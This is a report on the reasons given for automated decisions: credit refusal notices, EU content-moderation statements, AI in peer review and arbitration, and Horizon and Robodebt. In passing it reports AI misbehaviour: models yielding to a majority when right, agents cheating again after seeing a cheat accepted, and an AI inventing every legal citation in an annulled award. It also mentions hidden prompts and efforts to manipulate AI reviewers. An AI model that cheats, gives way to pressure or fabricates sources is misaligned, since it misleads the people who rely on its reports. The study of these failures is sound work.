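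Conferring can also reduce accuracy after everyone has answered. Carro and colleagues had panels of judges read a debate, answer separately and then discuss the case. Human judges' accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before discussion to 62.2% after. Among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for copies in the majority. Even when panels of three identical models didn't need to reach a consensus, dissenters gave in more often when they were right (26% of the time) than when they were wrong (18%).

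When the panels contained different models, the pattern reversed, and dissenters who were wrong gave in more often than those who were right. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. Accuracy started so low because the researchers had instructed some of the judges to hold false beliefs, so the exact rates wouldn't carry over to a bank. But it seems that discussion can help when panel members have different strengths, while identical copies mostly follow the majority.

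Separate first answers also help predict which verdicts will give way under pressure. In *Jagged Judges*, the best predictor was the strength of the majority among the nine models before any pressure began. It had an average correlation of 0.59 with how well verdicts held up, compared with 0.42 for a single model's consistency when asked repeatedly. An even split, which signals a fragile verdict, can show up only if the models answer before they see each other's work.

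The bank should therefore give the bakery's file to a different model without the memo, record its verdict, and only then show it the memo and ask for objections. It should use a fresh copy of the model for each file. Vaid found that agents who had seen a cheat accepted, and who stayed in the same conversation, cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. If the two verdicts on the bakery differ, a loan officer should read the file.

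The bank can also measure how much the memo influences the second model. It could take a few hundred old files, plant a factual error in each memo, such as listing a repaid debt as outstanding, and show the memo to the second model in half the cases. If the model repeats the error much more often when it has seen the memo, its agreement is very little evidence that the memo is correct.

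## Observed practice: reasons given for refused credit and removed posts

Lenders and online platforms already give people reasons for automated decisions, and the platforms do so billions of times a year. Scoring models and filters make many of these decisions, so the lender or platform has to work out the reasons separately.

### From a score to a notice

To produce an adverse action notice, a lender with a scoring model uses software to score the applicant, divide the shortfall among the inputs, and rank the inputs by their share of it. The lender then matches the top few to standard phrases called reason codes, such as "length of employment". Lenders often automate this matching but choose the phrases themselves, as Blattner, Stark and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). They may also have to add reasons from outside the model, such as a rule against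 lending to anyone who has been bankrupt.

The official commentary on Regulation B lets the lender measure a shortfall against the applicants who only just passed or against the average for all applicants. Suppose the bakery's bank uses a four-factor scorecard with a pass mark of 60, and the bakery scores 55.

| | Bakery | Average of narrow passes | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
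|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reserves | 10 | 12 | 2 | 21 | 11 |
| Years in business | 8 | 17 | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| Steady revenue | 12 | 15 | 3 | 17 | 5 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 18 | −7 | 20 | −5 |
| Total | 55 | 62 | 7 | 70 | 15 |

The main reason for the bakery's refusal is its age when it is compared with applicants who narrowly passed, but its lack of cash when it is compared with all applicants. Both calculations are correct. In this example, the businesses that narrowly pass are mostly old firms with little money, so the bakery's low reserves barely distinguish it from them. The baker would act differently on the two answers, since she can save money but can only wait for her business to get older.

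A notice with room for four reasons could list all three shortfalls, whichever baseline the bank used. With hundreds of inputs, the baseline can determine which reasons appear on the notice. Blattner and colleagues ask how much information a lender loses when it compresses as many as 10,000 inputs into four reason codes.

Lenders can also disagree about how to divide the shortfall. Suppose a more complex model gives the bakery an 18% risk of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%. A comparison business with healthy reserves, steady sales and little debt has a 2% risk. The bakery's debt adds 6 points. Thin reserves and a winter dip in sales would each add 1 point alone, but together they add 10, because a business with little saved may not survive a bad season.

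One way to find the main reason is to reset each input in turn. Healthy reserves alone would cut the risk from 18% to 9%, and so would steady winter sales. Less debt would cut it only to 12%. Low reserves and the winter dip in sales therefore tie as the main reason.

A popular alternative, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Thin reserves add 1 point if they come before the winter dip and 9 if they come after it, for an average of 5. The dip also gets 5, and debt gets 6. SHAP therefore ranks debt first, even though the bakery would be approved if it fixed only its reserves and still refused if it reduced only its debt.

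Both methods are correct, but they measure different things. SHAP divides the whole 16-point gap between the bakery and the comparison business among the factors, while resetting measures the effect of changing one factor. The three resets add up to 24 points, so they can't be shares of the gap. "Principal reason" could mean the factor with the largest share of the gap or the one with the largest effect when reset.

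### What separated good tools from poor ones

Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested the software that lenders use to explain credit refusals, in a project by the research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford academics. As of their July 2023 update, they knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools for consumer lending. They tested products from seven companies, including Zest AI, Fiddler and H2O.ai, alongside open-source tools. The tools had to explain why models had refused 3,000 credit card applicants. The models were trained on US credit records from 2009 to 2017 and ranged from simple ones to a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

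The researchers used two tests of fidelity, meaning how reliably a tool picked out inputs related to the refusal. In the first, they looked for other applicants who resembled the refused person on the inputs the tool had named. If those inputs were behind the refusal, the model should have refused most of these applicants too. In the second, a counterfactual re-run, they changed the named inputs in the applicant's favour and checked whether the predicted risk fell more than when they changed random inputs or inputs closely correlated with the named ones.

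Some tools did well on both tests, but others did no better than choosing correlated inputs, or even random ones. The good tools all used a version of SHAP and named the inputs that had raised the applicant's predicted risk the most. The weaker tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect, whether they raised or lowered the risk, or used LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one applicant. Ranking by size alone can put a spotless payment record near the top of the list of reasons for refusal because it lowered the applicant's predicted risk so much.

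The weaker tools worked well on simple models but poorly on complex ones. A lender that had checked its tool on an old scorecard could therefore send worse notices after upgrading its model, and nothing in the notices would show it.

The researchers also tested whether different tools named the same inputs for the same person. The good tools mostly agreed. They disagreed more on complex models, but largely about closely related inputs, such as mortgage payments that were 30, 60 or 90 days late. Most of the disagreement disappeared when the researchers accounted for these relationships. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues had reported more worrying results from a wider range of tasks. Popular attribution methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and data scientists generally had no principled way to choose between them.

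Blattner and colleagues couldn't say whether any tool had found the true reasons, because they had no known correct answers to check against. They could only compare the tools with each other and with random or correlated inputs. They also couldn't test the last step, in which a lender turns inputs into the phrases that applicants read, because their data supplier had hidden the names of some inputs. At that step, a lender could match even an accurate tool's output to a vague or misleading phrase.

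### True reasons and useful advice

The companies also had to suggest how each refused applicant could get approved within a year. For complex models, the suggested changes often weren't enough for approval unless they were very numerous or impractically large, because each input carries little weight. Changing broader groups of related inputs was a more plausible way to get approved.

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan had already argued in "The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons" (2020) that this kind of advice is harder to give than it looks. They considered lists of principal reasons and statements such as "you would have been approved with another $20,000 in the bank". Both single out a few inputs, and the recipient can't see the assumptions behind that selection.

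One assumption is that changing an input corresponds to something a person can do. The baker could add $20,000 to her account by borrowing it from her brother, which would raise her debt, or by postponing repairs to the old oven. Another assumption is that the bank can compare different kinds of change. It needs a common scale to call $20,000 a smaller change than two more years in business. It might base that scale on how widely applicants vary on each input, but that wouldn't measure how hard either change would be for the baker.

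Following the advice may also affect more than the loan. The baker could steady her revenue by dropping her seasonal cakes, but lose the customers who come for them. And by the time she reapplies a year later, the bank may have replaced the model, so the advice may no longer apply.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also worried about the power this gives lenders. If any of several changes would have led to approval, the bank can name the one that serves its own interests. It would have to learn much more about the baker's life than she may want to share before it could tell which change suits her best.

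Computer scientists have answered parts of this critique, some before it appeared. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who popularised counterfactual explanations in 2017, suggested giving people several alternatives. Berk Ustun and colleagues (2019) developed a method that recommends changes only to inputs a person can act on. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues (2021) proposed recommending actions and using a model of cause and effect to predict what else each action would change. Their method would catch the problem with the brother's loan, but somebody has to supply that model, and Blattner and colleagues point out that lenders can't learn it from their data alone.

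A notice can also help without containing good advice. If the baker reads "time in business" and discovers that the bank has recorded one year instead of three, she can have the record corrected. Regulation B doesn't require the bank to tell applicants how to reverse a refusal. If the bank does offer such advice, it should label it as advice and re-run the model to check that following it would have changed the decision.

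### Language models and the Federal Reserve

Much less is public about lenders that use language models. Trade reports describe banks whose AI drafts loan memos, but there seems to be no public count of how often such a draft supplies the reasons on a notice, or how often anyone tests those reasons before the notice goes out. The FinRegLab results don't apply directly, because the tools they cover assign weights to a fixed list of inputs, and the bakery's file has no such list.

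US regulators have expressed enthusiasm and concern about AI. Campbell's *Fed's Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, said in July that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should choose their own best uses for it. Michael Barr, another Federal Reserve governor, gave speeches on AI and inequality on 12 November 2026 and on AI and financial stability on 16 November. On 18 November, PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices.

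Suppose a lender refuses an applicant, and the notice correctly lists gaps in employment as a reason. She still can't tell whether the gaps count against her because they predict missed payments or because they stand in for her sex. An investigator has to compare many applicants to find out. The notice can at least help her look for mistakes, because, as PYMNTS points out, a lender that relies on a consumer report to refuse someone must identify the company that supplied it.

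### Billions of statements of reasons

Online platforms probably provide the largest public collection of stated reasons. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to send users a *statement of reasons* when they remove or restrict content. Since September 2023 they have also had to file these statements, without personal data, in a public database, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

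In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms for the previous 180 days, or about 245 every second. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reports that the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements by 16 November. Much of the total has little to do with social media posts. *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, a website that compiles the figures, shows that a few marketplaces dominate it and that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

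The share of statements marked automated depends on how each platform uses the label. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined all 630 million statements that eight large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their published reports but marked none of their statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible given that X typically acted on the same day the content appeared.

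Even the number of decisions is uncertain. The platforms' own reports and the database should give similar totals for content that platforms removed or restricted on their own initiative for breaking their terms. The totals are close for some platforms but very far apart for others.

| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
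| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |

For actions that followed users' notices of illegal content, the discrepancy was in the opposite direction, with about 1.76 million in the database and 2,961 in Snapchat's report. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is right. They suggest that different teams within a company may interpret the same rules differently. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but also with simple mistakes.

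### What the statements contain

Brandes read 25 statements from 25 platforms to see how well they explained the decisions. The form has a field for why the content broke the rule, but 18 statements didn't explain this anywhere in their free text, or 24 on a stricter reading. Most of the 18 repeated the rule or its category, described the process, or named no rule. One of the better statements named two permissions that a developer's browser extension had requested but didn't use, which the developer could check and fix.

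Some platforms plainly wrote entries just to fill a required field. One entered "VIDE", French for "empty", as the facts behind its decision. Another admitted that its moderators didn't know the date of the content, so it had copied the date of the decision to be able to upload the statement. A third listed five possible reasons.

The sample is small, nearly all of it comes from one day, and a language model coded it before Brandes checked the coding. But larger studies also find entries with little detail. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites research showing incomplete reporting and little use of the optional fields that would add detail. The public entries also omit some of what users receive. For example, the law requires the statement sent to a user to explain how to challenge the decision, but the public form has no field for this.

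The bank's model could easily fill every field with a fluent, specific paragraph. That would replace the empty explanations Brandes found but remove a useful warning sign. Readers can see that "VIDE" explains nothing, but they would find it much harder to spot an invented reason about a particular photograph.

### Appeals and reversals

Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

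One such body, the Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with 59% of the platforms' decisions, including 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave reported content up. The public database has no entries for decisions to leave content up, because platforms have to file statements only when they restrict something.

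These rates don't apply to moderation as a whole. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and 165 million appeals in about two years are few compared with billions of statements every six months. Still, the platforms reversed nearly 50 million decisions, so they often later judged their first decisions wrong, and appeals correct many mistakes.

A reversal on appeal doesn't show that the stated reason was false. Suppose a filter removes a photograph of a marble statue and the platform cites nudity. Nudity may well be what triggered the filter, in which case the explanation is faithful even though the decision is wrong. Another filter might remove a genuine scam because of the seller's country, while the platform cites fraud. Reviewers would uphold that removal on appeal, and nobody would learn that the seller's country had triggered it.

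### Checking a reason against its cause

Better forms can't solve this problem. Brandes wrote a record of a disputed decision, then falsified it by changing a dissenting vote to agreement and calling the result unanimous. The false version passed all four of his automated checks. He points out that a reader could discover the change only by comparing the record with something the decider hadn't written, such as the voting system's log.

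Platforms' stated reasons usually can't be compared with the content itself. The public database omits the content, so an outside researcher can count statements and find contradictions but can't re-run a decision. Even the Appeals Centre often can't see the content it is judging. In the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to provide it.

Blattner and colleagues could test their tools because they had both the applications and the models. A regulator could make similar tests possible for platforms by requiring them to keep the content and the version of the system for a random sample of decisions. In one of the statements Brandes read, a platform had rejected a picture under a rule against other sites' logos and watermarks. An inspector could crop out the logo and resubmit the picture several times. If the system accepted it, the logo was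 probably the cause. If the system kept rejecting it, the inspector would need to look for another reason, though the logo alone might still have been enough for a rejection.

The bank can test its reasons the same way before sending the notice, but the baker can't tell from the notice whether it did.

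## Observed practice: AI in editorial review and adjudication

In peer review and arbitration, people can usually respond before the decision is final, whereas a notice about a refused loan or a removed post arrives afterward, when the recipient can only complain or appeal. Language models now write some peer reviews and draft some arbitration rulings, and several institutions have published how they use them.

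### An AI review for every paper

AAAI, a large conference on AI research, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. In late 2025 its organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, alongside at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial.

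A language model examined each paper in five stages, covering problem framing, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then compiled a draft review, criticised it and revised it. Reviewing the whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and didn't replace any human reviewer.

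Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey forms, each rating either an AI review or a human one. On a five-point scale, the AI reviews scored higher on six of nine measures, with the largest lead (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. But respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor issues. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. Responding was voluntary, so the ratings may not represent everyone's view.

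Of the committee members who responded, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. If these respondents were typical, at least 3,000 papers had a committee member whose view changed because of the AI review.

The organisers also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in papers from the previous year's conference. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single request to review the paper. For errors about a paper's significance, the stage that looked for them caught 53%, but the final review mentioned only 45% because the system left out some problems it had found. An author reading the review could not look up the missing criticisms, though the organisers could because they had saved the output of every stage.

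### What is left of the rebuttal

AAAI reviewed papers in two phases. After the first, senior committee members used the human and AI reviews to decide which papers should continue. Authors whose papers reached the second phase could respond to every review, and the human reviewers and area chairs (the senior researchers who recommend decisions) then discussed the paper. Authors rejected after the first phase could not respond, even to point out, for example, that the AI had misread a table. The procedure did not include a step for the AI system to reply in either phase.

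A rebuttal can change a reviewer's mind, and it gives the area chair a second account of the paper. A reviewer who expects a rebuttal also has a reason to read the appendix before writing the review.

The area chair can use a rebuttal to an AI review in the same way as any other. Getting the model to revise its review is harder but possible. It won't remember the review, but a new instance could be given the paper, the review, the rebuttal and the saved output of each stage. That is a better record than most people have of a review they wrote two months ago. But models often change their answers in response to unfounded objections, so a chair should discount a retraction unless the rebuttal pointed to something in the paper.

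AI reviewers lack an incentive that human reviewers have to be careful. Human reviewers are usually anonymous to authors, but the chairs know who they are and can stop inviting the careless ones. A model faces no such penalty for raising a bad objection, but the author must still answer it. Suppose 10,000 papers reach the rebuttal stage and each paper's AI review includes one mistaken objection that takes an hour to answer. Authors would spend 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work for one person, answering mistaken objections from reviews that cost less than $10,000 in total to produce. A conference could avoid most of this work by requiring authors to answer an AI objection only if a human reviewer has adopted it.

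Authors have also tried to influence AI reviewers, and some AAAI respondents worried that people would start writing papers to suit the AI. When one system reviews every paper, a trick that works for one paper may work for thousands, though leaving scores to people limits the damage.

### AI that questions the reviewer

Another conference, ICLR, kept its human reviewers and had an AI system comment on their reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with this system on 44,831 reviews for the 2025 meeting. Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews selected for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer posted a selected review, the system could send comments on passages that were vague, rude or apparently mistaken. One reviewer had asked how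 a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table that seemed to give the answer, and the reviewer replaced the question with one about a newer version of Llama and a particular dataset.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. When a reviewer had been selected for feedback, authors' rebuttals were 6% longer and the reviewer's replies were 5.5% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The feedback seems to have made the discussion somewhat fuller without clearly changing the decisions.

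In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a post on the conference's blog, Zou and Thakkar report that LLM feedback improved reviews in 89% of cases. That figure comes from 100 revised reviews whose authors had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Nearly three-quarters of the reviews that received feedback didn't change.

Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback, so authors didn't know which criticisms a model had sharpened. But they were still arguing with a person who had chosen to make those criticisms and could change the score.

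ICML, a third conference, tried to control reviewers' private use of AI in 2026. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, describes its two sets of rules. One banned language models from reviewing altogether, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing prose but limited their use for assessment. The organisers used hidden prompts to identify possible violations of the ban, then rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break it. (ICML also offered authors AI feedback before they submitted, when they could still fix a proof or run another experiment.)

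Ye objects that detecting AI use doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the criticism and could defend it. A reviewer who checks a model's objection and agrees with it has made it their own, but one who pastes it in unread has submitted what Ye calls an *unowned judgment*, which no accountable person or institution is prepared to stand behind. Ye proposes checkpoints for the most important judgements, where someone must be able to explain and endorse the reasoning, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting it. A chair would probably have to apply this test in conversation, since a reviewer could ask a model to write the explanation too.

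### An arbitrator that drafts the award

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept a decision, called an award, from a private arbitrator instead of a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and limited it to cases that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, which excludes disputes that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth.

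The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require both sides to agree to AI-led arbitration and the claimant to pay $2,500. Each side submits its arguments and evidence on a fixed timetable. The AI then summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties can comment on the summaries. The AI picks the human arbitrator from the association's list, but the association will replace anyone a party objects to for bias or a similar reason.

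The parties don't see the next steps. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the AI summarises the key issues for the human arbitrator to edit, analyses them, and drafts an award with brief reasoning. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing. The award is due within five business days of the parties' deadline for comments. Afterwards, the parties can ask the arbitrator to correct clerical, typographical or calculation errors but not to reconsider the decision, and they agree never to call the arbitrator as a witness.

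Letting the parties check the summaries improves on ordinary practice, because people who lose a case often feel that the judge or arbitrator never understood their evidence. If the summary leaves out an email in which the owner approved extra work, the builder can say so before anyone decides. But an accurate summary can still lead to a bad analysis, and the parties see the reasoning only in the final award, when it is too late to answer it. They also can't tell how much of the draft the human arbitrator changed.

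The rules call the AI's work a "preliminary decision", but according to the association's website, only the human decides. The importance of that distinction depends on how carefully the human arbitrator reads. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal articles site, questions whether an arbitrator can check the AI's work properly and still save much time.

There is little experience with the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. *The AI Arbitrator* (May 2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not produced an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association advertises decisions 20–25% faster and costs 35–45% lower. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published three weeks before the launch, gives very similar figures and attributes them to early testing, so they are not results from real disputes.

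The association also sells a simulator, based on the same system, that predicts an outcome from one side's submission. A party could use it to test different versions of an argument and file the one it most often predicts will win. Unless the association limits or discloses these runs, a company that can afford many of them will have an advantage.

### A signature on someone else's reasoning

A Quebec court cancelled an arbitration award because the arbitrator relied too much on AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind. The arbitrator had sided with a health authority in a dispute over care homes, and an AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) quotes the court's finding that the arbitrator had "delegated part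 of his decision-making power". The court allowed arbitrators to use AI for assistance but not to let it drive the decision. The parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026).

In the American procedure, both parties agree in advance to let an AI make a preliminary decision, whereas the Quebec parties had chosen a person and were entitled to that person's judgement.

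The invented citations made the Quebec arbitrator's reliance on AI easy to prove. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance without these mistakes. If every citation had been real, the award would have looked like careful work, and the losing side would probably have had no grounds to challenge it. Better models will therefore make this kind of delegation harder to expose.

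Quebec's courts have since adopted a stricter rule for their own judges. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes the guidelines, which let judges use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to weigh evidence, reach a result or draft reasons. If judges follow this rule, it at least ensures that their own reasoning comes first.

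*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes how Nevada's employment department planned to use a Google service to draft rulings on appeals over unemployment benefits, which would cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. The AI would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would then sign the ruling if they agreed with it. If they disagreed, they would revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy.

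Pasquale, a law professor, objects that this produces reasons that nobody has thought through. In Pasquale's view, a ruling should reflect someone's engagement with the case, and a language model lacks the experience to understand what losing benefits would do to a claimant. Pasquale also cites an Australian case about land that First Nations women considered sacred. A minister who had a duty to consider their submissions relied on a summary, and the judges held that the minister had to know what the submissions themselves contained.

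The argument about experience would apply even if the AI made fewer mistakes than the referees, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who mainly wants claimants to get correct rulings quickly. Pasquale acknowledges that some scholars defend rubber-stamping as a way for overworked officials to reach decent decisions at a tolerable cost. The argument about summaries is harder to answer. A half-hour hearing produces a transcript of perhaps 4,500 words, which takes most people nearly 20 minutes to read. A referee who held the hearing would at least have heard the testimony, but anyone else who signed after five minutes would be relying on the AI's version of it.

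The claimant can go to court, but the court can't substitute its judgement for the referee's. If the AI misstates what a witness said and the referee signs, the court may defer to a finding that no person made.

The plan also makes it easier to agree than to disagree, because a referee who agrees only has to sign, while one who disagrees has to rewrite the ruling and trigger an investigation. These investigations could reveal a lot about the AI's mistakes, but a busy referee will learn to avoid triggering them. It would be better to have referees record an outcome and a sentence or two of reasons before they open the draft, and to also investigate a random sample of agreements. The department could also add known errors to drafts for old, closed cases and count how many its referees catch.

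### Canada's review of its visa system

Canada has gone further than most governments in publishing reviews of an automated system. Its immigration department uses software to sort temporary visa applications by complexity. The software can find applicants with simple cases eligible, but officers still screen them, and only officers can refuse anyone. The software is a decision tree rather than a language model, and it sorts applications through a series of fixed questions.

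The government published an impact assessment of the system and a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. Only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk ask for a long written answer. The assessment rates the system's overall impact as moderate. The peer reviewers praised the decision tree for its transparency and suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it is easier to explain.

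The assessment gives little detail about which facts determine an application's tier or how the tier affects the outcome. It covers bias testing by gender but includes little about nationality or wealth, and much of the supporting material isn't public. It also gives little weight to waiting, which people on Reddit linked to job offers, weddings and a baby's due date. One described a friend who was refused a visa for a four-hour layover because of insufficient funds, despite having reported C$1,500 for the stop.

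The Reddit evidence is limited. Only about 5% of the 3,227 posts were in the groups that Das and colleagues linked directly to these visas, and nothing shows that the software caused any particular delay or refusal. An officer must have refused the traveller with the layover. But the posts show what applicants want to know, and a review of the modelling method doesn't provide that information.

Officers don't see the sorting rules or the software's analysis. This safeguard keeps their judgement independent, but it also means they can't tell an applicant why a file went into the slower group.

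### Questioning a decision and questioning a system

The questions in the Canadian documents are about how a system works and how often it goes wrong, while a rebuttal is a way to question whether a decision was right in one case. The settings differ in how much they allow each kind of questioning.

| Setting | Questioning the decision | Questioning the system |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI-26 | Authors could reply if their paper reached the second phase, and people decided | Survey, planted errors, saved output from each stage |
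| ICLR 2025 | Authors could reply to the human reviewer but couldn't see the AI feedback | Randomised trial |
| AI Arbitrator | Parties comment on summaries but don't see the draft award | The association's own governance committee |
| Nevada's plan | Appeal to a court with limited power to overturn findings | Investigation when a referee disagrees with the AI |
| Canadian visas | An officer makes every refusal | Published assessment and peer review |

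AAAI could plant hundreds of errors and measure how many its AI reviewer caught, a test that would exhaust human reviewers. But an author can't tell from a 64% catch rate whether the AI missed something in a rival's paper or misread a table in their own. The author needs a chance to reply, and someone with the authority to act on it.

Replies can also improve the tests. When a rebuttal convinces an area chair, or a builder corrects a summary, the institution learns about a mistake in a real case, which may be very different from those a model plants. But if it counts only these mistakes, it will miss every error that nobody noticed or had the chance to challenge, including all those in papers that AAAI rejected in the first phase. It would also have to check a random sample of unchallenged cases.

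## Disputes and surveys: the people who must challenge a decision

Few institutions check random samples of unchallenged decisions. The people affected usually have to find and prove mistakes themselves, often against an organisation that holds all the records. Most of the best-documented disputes involve software much simpler than a language model, and one depended on basic arithmetic.

### A computer that courts presumed reliable

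From the late 1990s, the UK's Post Office ran its branch accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them. The Law Gazette reports that more than 900 were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015.

A change in the law had made these cases easier to win. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. According to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*, the Post Office told the Law Commission in 1995 that it would struggle to prosecute unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate. Parliament repealed the rule, and courts now presume that a computer was working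 correctly, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). If the defence shows that it may not have been, the prosecution has to prove that it was.

Subpostmasters had little chance of showing this, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults. Lee Castleton, who had no lawyer, argued in a 2007 civil case that his shortfall of about £26,000 wasn't real. He lost, and the judge ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000 as well.

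In 2019, 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, proved that Horizon had bugs that could create false shortfalls. Their lawyers had obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, and an independent expert had analysed it. Mayer Brown records that an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

People still disagree about how much the presumption was to blame. The Ministry of Justice attributes the miscarriages to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, according to the New Law Journal. That is a fair description, but the Post Office would have found it much harder to withhold the error log if it had been required to prove that Horizon was working.

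In March 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records one of them citing France, Germany and India as countries with stricter rules whose criminal courts still function. The peers withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated that she preferred to change the court rules. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that the committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with those peers, but worried about the consequences of making parties prove that a computer was working in every case that used its output. The draft is meant to improve compliance with existing evidence law, so the presumption remains.

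Abolishing the presumption that computers work properly wouldn't be enough for language models. Horizon was malfunctioning when it produced false shortfalls, but a language model that gives thin reserves as the reason when the baker's address changed the decision may be working exactly as its developers built it.

### A debt that people had to disprove

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had claimed too much in welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging assigns the student an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the student correctly reported earning nothing. The government would then ask for the benefits back unless the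 student could disprove the debt, which might mean finding payslips from five years earlier.

Some people did challenge their debts successfully. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal. An appeal would have risked a binding ruling against the whole scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't cite them.

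Only a test case stopped the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid first sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, but the government cancelled her debt before the court could rule. Victoria Legal Aid then sued on behalf of Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis. By then the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission later found internal legal advice from 2014, before the scheme began, warning that averaging probably wasn't lawful.

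A better explanation of the calculation would have helped people see the mistake sooner, but the scheme continued for more than two years after Carney clearly explained the mistake in 2017. A bank could do the same by quietly approving each applicant who complained and leaving the model unchanged. A regulator could guard against this by requiring the bank to look for similar cases whenever it reverses a decision.

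### Scores that nobody could check

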